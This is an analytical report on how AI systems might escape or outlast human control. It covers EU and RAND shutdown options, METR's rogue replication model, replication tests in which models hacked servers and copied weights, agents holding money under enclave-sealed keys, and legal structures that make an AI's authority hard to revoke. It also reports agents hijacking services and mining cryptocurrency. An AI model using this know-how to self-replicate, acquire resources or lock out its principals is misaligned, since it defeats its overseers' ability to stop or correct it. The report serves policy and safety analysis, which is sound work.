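The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *Article 93* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" first, and if the provider of a high-risk model offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make that offer binding and take no further action. It can also fine companies or cut off their access to the EU market, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

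Elsewhere the Act defines withdrawing an AI system as preventing further supply, and recalling it as getting it back or disabling it where people already have it. The provider of an open-weight model could withdraw it by taking down its own download page, but has no means of recalling copies that other people hold.

The European Commission says that the AI Act's rules apply to companies outside the EU and to models released free of charge. An open licence does not exempt a model in the Act's "systemic risk" category, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). But Article 93 is addressed to providers, and someone who only runs a downloaded copy is not normally a provider. National authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems built on other companies' models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory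 Powers*. They would therefore have to find those operators and deal with them one by one.

European enforcement has moved much more slowly than the American order did. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, and the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. Arab 48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies. These requests were about compliance rather than an emergency, so they are weak evidence of how quickly the Commission would act in an emergency. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, says that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. The tools in Article 93 would help most while a provider could still shut down the system.

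American lawmakers have proposed that developers build a "kill switch" into their models to suspend or shut them down when the risk is severe (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A developer could easily shut down a model on its own servers, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could run them in software without the switch.

### RAND's study of last resorts

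If a dangerous AI had spread around the world and operators could not or would not stop it, a government might consider attacking the infrastructure it ran on. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, of the American research organisation RAND, examined three ways the United States might do this alone and at short notice. He assumes an AI that threatens humanity and can survive without human maintainers, a far more extreme case than an open-weight model that a few operators refuse to withdraw.

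The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, so the computers inside a data centre might survive while the electricity grid outside failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer thinks this option may not be viable.

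Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies to spread or coordinate, but it would not remove any of them. One method is to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States. If each independently had a 90 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all twelve would comply is only 28 per cent. Even if they all did, stored records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI might use the numerical addresses directly.

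The largest network companies could also stop announcing the routes that carry internet traffic, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States. Cutting physical connections would take longer still, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, although private links and satellites would still work. People would then have to find the remaining copies without the internet, while banks, emergency services and industrial control systems struggled to operate.

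The third option is to release other software against the rogue AI. One kind would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needed. Another, which Vermeer calls "hunter/killer AI", would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The hunter/killer AI might have an advantage, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative, and a program free enough to defeat a rogue AI might itself escape human control.

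Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable once an AI has spread worldwide, which makes prevention more important. He left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, but he thinks they would probably be better wherever people could identify the target. Many countries could take such measures at once if they had agreed on a plan beforehand. Like a common order, the plan would make operators' decisions less independent of one another. It could also specify what evidence a cloud company needs before it stops a model, and who will confirm that the model has stopped.

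## Copies that run without an operator

A shared emergency plan would set out when companies and governments should stop a model. If a copy ran without an operator, nobody could carry out the plan. The copy would also have no principal, because no person could end its authority.

A copy without an operator would need its own weights, stored where the developer couldn't delete them. It would also need hardware, and either an income to pay for it or a victim who paid without knowing it. And it would have to keep running after people discovered it. Open-weight models meet the first requirement on the day of release, though whoever downloads and runs one is its operator. A closed model would meet it only if the model copied its weights off the developer's servers or somebody stole them.

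No AI system is known to have met all four. Sourbut (2026) writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents have already broken out of their own confinement and into other people's systems, but that full escape is still hypothetical. His running example is the attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, by agents that still had an operator, OpenAI, which was testing them.

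An agent can also look ownerless to outsiders when it isn't. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* describes a fleet of agents on Tencent's cloud that tried to get around a mapping service's protections to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. Volunteer researchers discovered the agents, and Tencent later confirmed that they came from evaluations of other companies' models.

### METR's analysis of rogue replication

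In November 2024 METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, about AI agents that acquire resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown outside anyone's control. METR found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents, and thought authorities could not practically shut down computer clusters the agents had hidden. Its researchers disagreed about how large the population would get, specifically whether agents barely able to survive would ever control more computing power than 10,000 H100s (Nvidia data-centre GPUs).

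That threshold is lower than the 16,384 GPUs on which Meta trained Llama 3, but reaching it would still be expensive. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. At that price, renting 10,000 H100s would cost between $219 million and $350 million a year.

A large population of copies might survive because GPUs are spread among many firms and individuals, some sellers do little to vet buyers, and a single installation uses too little electricity to stand out. If the agents worked in many separate groups, discovering one would not expose the others. Governments have rarely eliminated hacker networks or insurgencies completely, even with great effort, and AI agents might be harder to eliminate because they can copy themselves.

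The counterargument is that growth makes the agents easier to find. More agents need more money and hardware, and each purchase is another chance for somebody to notice. Governments could also cut them off from most of the supply of new GPUs, which come from a few manufacturers. Those manufacturers could screen buyers more carefully once the danger was clear, while the agents' existing GPUs wore out. Legitimate companies with far more hardware would also undercut the agents' prices.

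Both arguments could be right. Hidden agents might be very hard to eliminate yet never become numerous, which would make them a lasting nuisance more than a route to power. METR gave the threat lower priority than others. One good reason to do so is that a model capable of surviving alone could probably do more damage inside its developer, where it would start with much more compute and access.

AI companies have also given replication less weight. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy once listed autonomous replication as a capability that would trigger stronger safeguards. The company reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays releases.

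### Evaluations since then

Models have become much better at the component skills. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests them on simplified tasks such as buying compute from a cloud provider, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers 11 of these. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at obtaining money and compute, and struggled to install a copy on new hardware and keep their access to it. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a system would have to complete every stage in sequence unnoticed.

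A score of 60 per cent on separate tasks implies a much lower score for the whole sequence. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages, it would complete all four in about 13 per cent of attempts. A system that could retry freely would still succeed after about eight attempts on average, so a lot depends on whether a failed attempt would lead to its detection.

In earlier experiments, reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave their systems the computers they needed and treated the ability to acquire resources as a separate question. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research had models break into a test server before copying a model onto it. These are their results for seven models, excluding runs in which a model refused.

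| Model | Gained full control of the server | Left a working copy there |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (open-weight) | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 58% | 33% |

The older Claude models always gained access but rarely left a working copy, so most of the improvement came in installation, one of the stages where AISI had found models weak. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33 per cent with GPT-5.4. The latter figure excludes the 46 of 82 runs in which GPT-5.4 refused, and counting those as failures lowers it to 15 per cent.

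The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own, so their scores don't measure whether a closed model could get its weights out of its developer's servers. The Qwen models copied their own weights. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

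The researchers made this much easier than it would be outside a test. Each server had one known type of weakness, suitable GPUs and no defences, and the agent knew where to find it. Air and colleagues think finding powerful, reachable and vulnerable servers would probably be the main bottleneck in practice. Nobody was trying to remove the copies, so the experiment did not test the fourth condition.

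The newest results concern cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that a model with 9 billion parameters got AI software running on eight of nine types of hardware. The two Anthropic researchers also ran a model across 15 inexpensive Android TV boxes, according to Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI*. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in tests that left out some security measures.

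Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They call this a rough projection and say they do not yet have "a full rogue replicator". The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that their experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

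All these tests measure the ability to replicate. In nearly all of them, someone told the model to do it, and Air and colleagues note that AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations.

### A population can outlast its members

A copy running on somebody's television box has very insecure access, since the owner can unplug the box. But the population of copies survives if new ones appear faster than people remove old ones.

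Suppose the number of copies would double every D days if nobody removed any, and that people remove half of any group of copies within L days. The population then doubles every T days, where

1/T = 1/D − 1/L

Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days for a replicator on household devices. The table assumes five.

| Time for people to remove half the copies (L) | What happens to the population |
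|---|---|
| 20 days | Doubles about every 7 days |
| 10 days | Doubles every 10 days |
| 5 days | Stays the same |
| 2 days | Halves about every 3 days |

Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Removal takes longer than detection, and the owner of a smart oven may never check for one. On these assumptions the number of copies would grow, even though each device they run on has someone who could switch it off. The copies would own nothing, but no single person could end access for all of them.

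The formula assumes an endless supply of vulnerable devices, but the supply would run down, and a manufacturer could remove a large part of it at once by fixing a common flaw. Internet providers could also block the traffic between copies. An AI replicator might cope with this better than ordinary malware because it could work out how to use unfamiliar devices, but Zhou and Freeman assumed easier access to devices than it would really have. Their value for D is a guess, because the system it describes does not exist.

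### Hardware, income and age

Frontier models need hardware that is scarce and expensive. An H100 GPU holds 80 gigabytes, so a copy of GLM-5.2, at 744 gigabytes, would need ten, which rent for roughly $220,000 to $350,000 a year. Compressing the weights would reduce the number of GPUs, usually with some loss of quality. A model ten times larger would need about a hundred. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model that copied itself across four servers in Palisade's test, can run on a single data-centre GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and Air and colleagues think it would fit on consumer hardware. The hardware objection is therefore strong for the largest models, but it weakens each time a small model catches up with an older large one.

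Having to earn income limits how large an operation can grow more than whether it can survive. Agents running on one hidden installation might cover its rent with ordinary online work. To pay for 10,000 H100s by defrauding people of $10,000 each, they would need at least 60 victims a day. Fraud on that scale would produce many complaints, and police and banks could trace some of the payments even if the agents took cryptocurrency.

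An AI system can avoid renting computing power by stealing it. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes an agent that hijacked exposed AI services, so that the victims paid for its computing. It also installed software that mined cryptocurrency. The security company Symantec caught the agent with a decoy, to which it revealed its entire instructions. People had built the agent and written those instructions, so it had a principal, but the case shows how a copy without one could cover its running costs through theft. It also shows how a system that has to keep seeking resources from strangers will eventually approach a researcher.

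An isolated copy would also become outdated, because its weights would stay the same while maintained models improved and defenders used the newer models against it. Claude's success rate in Palisade's test rose from 6 to 81 per cent between May 2025 and February 2026, so a copy could fall far behind in nine months. Its work would lose value too, because customers could buy better work for less.

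A copy running without an operator could keep up by switching to a newer open-weight model. Some agents in Palisade's tests chose to download weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first server. But the new model might not pursue the same goals. Written instructions could probably be passed to it, as they were between copies of the same model in the run across four servers. Goals that came from the old model's training would probably be lost, so a system that cared about them would have a reason not to upgrade. It could try to train its successor, but that takes more hardware than running a model.

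### Finders, keepers and bounties

Fagan argues that the law should quickly assign an owner to any working copy that nobody can trace to one. He reasons that an ownerless AI pays no tax and compensates nobody for the harm it does, so it can undercut competitors who do both. When the creator is known, he would apply the principle that gives a newborn calf to the owner of the cow. Untraceable cloud software would belong to the first party to take custody of it, a rule he bases on the law on wild animals. Under that law, a captured animal that escapes and stays at large long enough becomes wild again, and he thinks a lost AI would probably be treated the same way.

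Some copies would cost more to capture than they were worth. Fagan proposes that governments or charities pay a bounty for these. If the AI is malicious, the reward could go to whoever first eliminates it or takes custody of it. He rejects automatic government ownership because the government would not control the AI until somebody secured it, and its claim would discourage everyone else from trying.

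His rule would, in practice, give a single copy a principal again. By the time the finder got title, they would already have custody of the code and could usually switch the program off. The law would recognise this existing control and attach taxes and liability to it.

The comparison with wild animals fails when there are several copies. A hunter who catches an elk removes it from the forest, but a finder who takes custody of one server leaves the copies on other servers running. If the law gave the finder title to all the copies, the finder would own hidden copies they could not control and would be the principal of those copies in name only. Fagan sees the same fault in government ownership.

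Bounties could still help if hunters worked faster than the copies multiplied. A population of 1,000 that doubled every ten days would grow by about 70 a day, so hunters would have to capture that many each day to stop the growth. At $10,000 per capture, that would cost $700,000 a day. Holding a population of ten steady would cost only $7,000 a day, which supports Fagan's emphasis on speed. But a bounty for each copy would also reward people for making copies and handing them in, which would be easy with an open-weight model.

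The finder's interests could also be a problem. Someone who captured a profitable AI would have a reason to keep it running, and might understand its aims no better than its creator did. Someone who found a dangerous one might leave it alone if ownership made them liable for what it did next. The rule would also encourage people to break into systems that only looked abandoned, and the agents on Tencent's cloud might have looked that way. Fagan notes that hacking laws and cloud contracts now forbid this kind of capture, and that lawmakers and cloud companies would have to change them first.

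## Cryptocurrency that no principal can reclaim

Someone who captured an ownerless AI under Fagan's rule might get its server and code but not its money. Anyone who knows the secret number that controls a sum of cryptocurrency can spend it, but engineers can now store that number inside a chip where no person can read it. A company that let an AI agent hold the company's money this way would have the same difficulty getting it back.

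### What it means to hold cryptocurrency

A bank keeps the official record of its customers' balances and can correct it. Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two largest cryptocurrencies, each rely instead on a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers copy and update together. The ledger shows each address's balance but no names. Every address has a *private key*, a secret number chosen at random from about 10^77 possibilities, so nobody can realistically guess it.

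To make a payment, the holder's software writes a message such as "move 2 ether from this address to that one" and signs it with the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can work out the private key from the public one. The computers on the network check that the signature is valid and that the address has enough money, then record the transfer. They don't check whether a person or a program made the signature, so a program can spend money as easily as a person can.

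An issuer can cancel an access token, but a private key has no issuer, so nobody can cancel it or reset it if it is lost. Anyone with a copy of the key can move all the funds it controls. A person who gives an AI a key and keeps a copy can therefore still recover the funds, unless the AI has already moved them to an address of its own.

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that cryptocurrency is more dangerous than bank money in an AI agent's hands because a bank can freeze an account or reverse a payment, while a blockchain generally allows neither. This also makes an agent's mistakes expensive. An agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, sent $100,000 worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, to an attacker who had secretly given it a command.

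### Four ways to hold an agent's money

The risk depends on who can produce a valid signature. One of the four arrangements below uses a smart contract, a blockchain program that holds money and pays it out according to its code.

| Arrangement | Who can move the money | How people can stop the AI from spending | What happens to the money if the AI stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person holds the key | The person | Refuse to sign | The person still has it |
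| A person and the AI must both sign | Neither alone | Refuse to sign | Nobody can move it, unless the person has a spare key |
| A smart contract sets limits | The AI, within the limits | Lower the limits or remove the AI's key, if the contract allows it | The owner can withdraw it, if the contract allows it |
| Sealed hardware generates the key | The program inside | Stop the machine | Nobody can move it, unless the designers arranged a release |

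Companies sell versions of several of these. In March 2026 the payments company MoonPay announced that its agents could work with Ledger's hardware wallets, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain vendor's blog. The agent plans and queues transactions, but only the Ledger device can sign them. This is safe, but it is slow if a person has to approve thousands of small payments.

Limits on payments let an agent transact without a person approving each one. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes signing services that check each payment against a list of approved recipients, a maximum value and a maximum rate. With a cap of $1,000 a day, a rogue agent would need 100 days to empty a $100,000 wallet. The same cap would have blocked Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 tip.

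The sealed hardware in the last row is a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave. It runs a program in protected memory, so even the machine's administrator should not be able to read the program's secrets or alter what it does.

When a cryptocurrency key is kept in an enclave, the principal loses control of the money only if the enclave accepts instructions from the agent's program and nobody else. The signing service Turnkey keeps its customers' keys in enclaves, but an agent can get a signature only by making an authenticated request. The customer can presumably cancel that authentication, which would stop the agent from spending.

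### The 2024 experiment with a sealed key

Researchers from the AI group Nous Research and from Flashbots, an Ethereum research organisation, built an agent of this kind, called TEE_HEE. It went live on 29 October 2024, according to Phala, whose software it ran on. The agent had its own account on X (formerly Twitter) and could send and receive ether. Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free* explains that developers can't prove they have forgotten a password they have seen, so TEE_HEE's developers had to make sure they never saw the final one.

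The developers first created an email account and an X account and gave both passwords to a program running in an enclave on an Intel processor. The program checked that the email account had no recovery options, then replaced its password with one it generated. It logged in to X, changed that password too, and linked the account to the email address it now controlled. It also removed any phone number and connected apps and ended every open session, because each of these could have let the developers back in. Finally, it obtained an access token for posting and began to post every 30 minutes.

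Giving the program control of the money was much simpler, because no company had to recognise a change of owner. The program generated an Ethereum private key inside the enclave and never sent it out.

To show outsiders that this had happened, the enclave produced a certificate that they could trace to Intel's public key. The certificate included the name of the X account and a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the software and its settings. The program would produce a certificate with that name only after changing the passwords. Anyone could therefore compile the published code, compare the fingerprints and conclude that this program, on genuine Intel hardware, had taken over the account.

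The certificate did not cover the language model that decided what the agent would post. That model ran elsewhere, through a service called OpenRouter, which the developers say they trusted to run it faithfully. Anyone able to alter the model's replies could have influenced the agent without learning any passwords. X could also have suspended the account, and the email provider could have closed the mailbox.

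The seal also requires trust. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that users must believe the manufacturer built the chip as promised and kept no copy of its key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recalls a talk, given a month after TEE_HEE's launch, which argued that the physical security of enclaves is brittle. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated the TEE.fail attack, which extracted secrets from current Intel and AMD enclaves using equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs access to the machine, which its owner and the data centre's staff have.

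The developers could end the experiment at any time because, as they put it, "we can simply pull the power plug". They had also programmed the enclave to reveal the account credentials after seven days, so that they could recover the account or pass it to another AI. Nous Research does not mention a similar release for the Ethereum key. If the key stayed sealed and somebody unplugged the machine for good, nobody could spend any ether held at that address.

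The experiment therefore showed that developers can lock themselves out of an agent's accounts, but it didn't show that the agent could survive without the developers. Releasing the accounts after a week was a sensible precaution, but a developer who wanted the agent to keep them indefinitely could omit that step.

### Truth Terminal and the wallets of 2026

Truth Terminal, the best-known rich AI, has never had this kind of control. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher in New Zealand, created it in 2024 as a chatbot that posts on X. That October, after its posts inspired a token called Goatseus Maximus, some people began to call it the first AI millionaire, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*.

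According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, Ayrey wrote at the time that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity. All Global News' *Truth Terminal* values the wallet at about $37.5 million and says that withdrawals need approval from both Ayrey and a council. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reports that the founder sold Truth Terminal's holding of another token, Fartcoin, to a private buyer. The BBC article *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025) says that Ayrey asks the bot what it wants and works to carry out its wishes. He could stop doing so, and Truth Terminal would then be unable to spend anything.

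Most agents handle far smaller sums. Many use x402, a payment system that Coinbase introduced in 2025. A website replies to an agent's request with a price, and the agent's wallet pays it, without an account or a person's approval. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports figures from the analysis company Chainalysis showing more than 165 million payments, worth over $50 million in total, by September 2026. On Base, Coinbase's own network, 87 per cent of the payments were for 10 cents or less, and agents bought access to AI models more than anything else.

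These figures measure payments, not savings, so they don't show how much money agents hold or who has the keys to it. Even so, $50 million is a small sum for gaining power. At the prices Air and colleagues give, everything agents have ever spent through x402 would rent 10,000 H100s for 7 to 12 weeks.

### What people can still freeze, refuse or rewrite

Agents mostly pay in stablecoins, tokens that a company issues and promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually one dollar each. The issuer of a major stablecoin can normally freeze the tokens at any address. Circle, the American company that issues the stablecoin USDC, said that 99.3 per cent of the value of x402 payments between agents was in USDC, according to iProUP's *Agentes de IA hicieron 66,3 millones de pagos con stablecoins*. Circle alone could therefore freeze nearly all the money that agents currently use in x402, if it knew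 which addresses to freeze.

An agent could avoid this by holding ether or bitcoin, which have no issuer. But their prices can change a lot, and the agent might still need an exchange to convert them into ordinary money. Exchanges can refuse suspicious customers, and many must check customers' identities. Marino and Juels expect agents to find ways around such checks, for example by using exchanges in countries with lax rules or services that mix many people's coins. An agent that buys only from sellers who accept cryptocurrency doesn't need an exchange.

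Past thefts give some idea of how much people can recover. The figures are approximate.

| Case | Amount taken | What people froze or recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | 3.6 million ether, then worth $50 million | All of it, by rewriting the ledger |
| Bitfinex, 2016 | 120,000 bitcoin | 94,000 bitcoin in 2022, after investigators found the private keys in an online file |
| Poly Network, 2021 | $610 million | The stablecoin issuer Tether froze $33 million, and the hacker chose to return nearly all the rest |
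| Bybit, 2025 | $1.5 billion, mostly in ether | 4 per cent frozen after two months |

In the Poly Network case, Tether could freeze only its own tokens, about 5 per cent of the total. The Bitfinex recovery depended on finding the keys, which would be much harder if they existed only inside an enclave. Both thefts were famous, and many people were investigating them. An AI that earned its money quietly might attract no investigation, but one that had become an obvious danger would probably attract a much larger investigation than these thefts did.

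The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum. A flaw let an attacker withdraw money repeatedly before the contract updated the balance. The fund's rules kept the stolen ether locked for about a month, which gave people time to respond. On 20 July 2016, most of the network switched to new software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and kept the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the coins.

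The private keys had not changed, but most people had stopped using the ledger on which the attacker owned the money. This resembles Hume's view that a person's property depends on what everyone else recognises. A community could in principle also abandon a ledger on which an AI owned money.

The community probably wouldn't rewrite the ledger for a modest sum. The DAO held about 14 per cent of all ether at the time, so a large part of the community had money at stake. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a contract that hundreds of Ethereum wallets relied on, freezing about 513,000 ether, then worth some $150 million. The owners asked for another change to the ledger, but the community did not agree to one. To recover an AI's coins, the community would also have to know which address held them and act before the AI spent them, for example on computing power.

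### Money that nobody can spend

A sealed key can keep everyone else from the money, but it doesn't give the AI possession, because the AI can spend the money only while somebody lets it run. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pays its own bills but still runs on one host's machine, so the host can disable it "irrespective of its balance". The agent needs both money and compute, and securing the money doesn't reduce its risk of losing compute.

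If the host stops such an agent, its money is stranded, because the principal can't reclaim it and the AI can't spend it. That might be good when the AI is dangerous, but it also gives the principal a reason to hesitate before removing the agent. Suppose an agent could cause a $1 billion loss and would cost $1 million to remove. By the earlier decision rule, its principal should remove it if the probability of harm is above 0.1 per cent. If removal would also strand $37.5 million that the principal would otherwise receive, the threshold rises to nearly 4 per cent, even if the agent makes no threat. Designers can keep the money from being stranded with a contract that returns it if the agent stops sending regular signals.

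An AI could protect its money against the loss of one machine by copying the key to others, but every copy gives people another chance to find the key. Suppose that each year, every machine has a 10 per cent chance of shutting down permanently and a 5 per cent chance of having its copy of the key extracted, and that all these events are independent.

| Where the key is | Chance that the AI loses the key | Chance that somebody else gets it |
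|---|---|---|
| One machine | 10% | 5% |
| Full copies on five machines | 0.001% | 23% |
| Five pieces, any three of which can sign | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Splitting the key protects well against separate accidents, but much less well against a single flaw that exposes every enclave of the same make or a single warning that leads all the hosts to act. The AI would also have to pay for five machines.

Smart contracts are a more serious exception to the rule that stopping an AI strands its money. Marino and Juels describe a contract that offers a bounty for a crime and pays out automatically, perhaps long after the AI that wrote it has been shut down. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) notes that a contract can itself buy computing power on some networks. An AI might leave money in a contract that would pay a new host to restart the AI. The host would need the AI's weights, and the contract would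 need a reliable way to check that the right program was running. A contract can't adapt its offer if nobody accepts, but the offer could still attract takers years later.

### What the money buys while the AI runs

An AI with its own wallet can already pay for its own inference. Venice.ai sells access to open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account, according to *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*. Qu and colleagues add that OpenRouter and some cloud services also accept cryptocurrency. In the Spore.fun experiment, agents running in enclaves held their own wallets and paid for their own use of models. The operator of any single machine can always switch it off, so the claim in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* that no human could intervene to stop such agents is too strong for an agent running on one machine.

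All of these purchases are delegated access. If Truth Terminal could sell its tokens for the full $37.5 million, it could rent enough GPUs to run one copy of GLM-5.2 for more than a century, or 10,000 H100s for six to nine weeks, but the hosts could cancel either rental. The money would not come close to paying for a chip factory. To buy land or a building, the AI would normally need a legal owner, such as a company or a trust, to act for it.

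The wallet would be most useful when a principal tried to cut the agent off. Once the bank cancels the furniture maker's payment card, an agent that depends on the card can't rent another server, but an agent with its own coins could keep replacing the servers it lost. Its principal could no longer stop it by withholding money, and people would have to persuade its hosts to refuse it service.

An agent's savings would eventually run out, so it would also need to earn money to keep running. There is little evidence yet that agents can do so for long. Qu and colleagues cite a test in which one leading agent completed only 2.5 per cent of freelance projects to a professional standard, though that result is from 2025 and newer models are probably better. Developers would also want some of the income, and Qu and colleagues expect early self-funding agents to share a wallet with their developer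 or pay it a kind of tax. A shared wallet would let the developer cut off the agent's funds, which a sealed key would otherwise prevent.

One agent reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Some systems now cost about $1 an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous work. At that rate, the agent would have had about $32 left, enough for about another 32 hours.

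## Legal routes to authority or property that cannot be withdrawn

An agent with a sealed key can pay for a server, but it can't sign a lease that a court would enforce for it, because courts enforce leases for legal persons, normally humans and organisations such as companies. An AI system could benefit from the law through a person or company that acts for it, or by becoming a legal person itself. Some of these arrangements are hard to undo, even for the people who set them up.

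### Revocable and irrevocable agency

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Under the American rules in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), either side can end the agent's authority at any time, whatever they agreed beforehand. The authority ends once the other side has notice. According to Williston's *The Law Of Contracts*, a principal who has promised not to revoke can still do so but must pay damages. If the furniture maker hired a human buyer for two years and dismissed her after one, she might claim her lost pay, but she would have no right to go on buying.

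Her orders might still bind the furniture maker for a while. A supplier can enforce them if it reasonably believes she still works there because nobody has told it otherwise. To withdraw her authority completely, the company has to tell its suppliers as well as her.

The main exception is a *power given as security*, which protects the holder's property or secures a debt. The textbook section *Sec. 91. By Terms Of Original Agreement* gives an example in which A lends P $1,000 and, as security, P authorises A to collect certain debts that other people owe P. P cannot revoke this authority. If P had instead hired A to sell land on commission, P could have revoked the authority at any time and paid damages. A expects to make money in both cases, but only the authority to collect debts secures something P owes A apart from the job itself.

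The lender keeps the power even if P tries to revoke it, loses mental capacity, or dies and the debt continues. The power ends when P repays the loan, when using it becomes illegal or impossible, or when the lender gives it up. P can therefore still recover control by repaying the loan.

A system without legal personality can't hold such a power, because nobody can owe it a debt and it has no title to protect. It could still benefit if a lender used it to exercise the lender's own power. Suppose the furniture maker borrows $500,000 from a bank and authorises the bank to collect what shops owe the furniture maker. The bank gives the work to an AI system. Until the furniture maker repays the loan, it can't stop the collections by revoking the authority. Only the bank, which the furniture maker doesn't control, can withdraw the system's authority or switch it off at will. If the furniture maker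 would otherwise withdraw the authority at a rate of 1 a year and the bank at 0.1, the arrangement lowers the combined hazard from 1.1 to 0.1.

### Trusts and companies

In a trust, a trustee holds title to property and must use it for somebody's benefit or, under some laws, for a stated purpose. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, allows certain trusts with a purpose but no beneficiary to last up to 21 years. An owner could try to set one up to pay for an AI system's computing. At a 5 per cent return, about $350,000 would earn enough to rent a GPU continuously at $2 an hour.

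Someone who set up an irrevocable trust to keep an AI running couldn't take the money back, but a court would have to accept that purpose as valid. The AI would own nothing and couldn't sue a trustee who stopped paying, so a person would have to enforce the trust on its behalf. The court could also replace the trustee or release money that wasn't needed to keep the AI running.

A company can own land, hire people and sue, and its managers can let an AI system make its decisions. Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires a corporation's directors to be human, so the directors could overrule the system. Limited liability companies are more flexible. Their owners can sign an operating agreement that commits the company to carry out the system's decisions, though they can normally change the agreement later. Wyoming's 2021 law on blockchain-based companies let algorithms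 manage them, but only if people could update the underlying smart contracts.

Owners might try to give up their control by handing their votes to someone who has promised to follow the AI system. A proxy, which is authority to vote another person's shares, can be irrevocable if it meets certain legal conditions. In *Daniel v. Hawkins* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court agreed with the lower court that one irrevocable proxy did not bind a later buyer of the shares. The law firm Morris James explains that a proxy must clearly and unambiguously state that it binds later owners, because separating votes from the financial interest in shares is unusual and significant. A lawyer could presumably draft a proxy that meets this requirement.

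### Bayern's company without members

In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed a way to leave a company without owners. A founder forms an LLC as its only member and signs an operating agreement requiring it to follow an autonomous system's decisions. The founder then transfers property to the company and withdraws. The company still owns the property, and the agreement still gives legal effect to the system's decisions, but no human member remains to overrule them.

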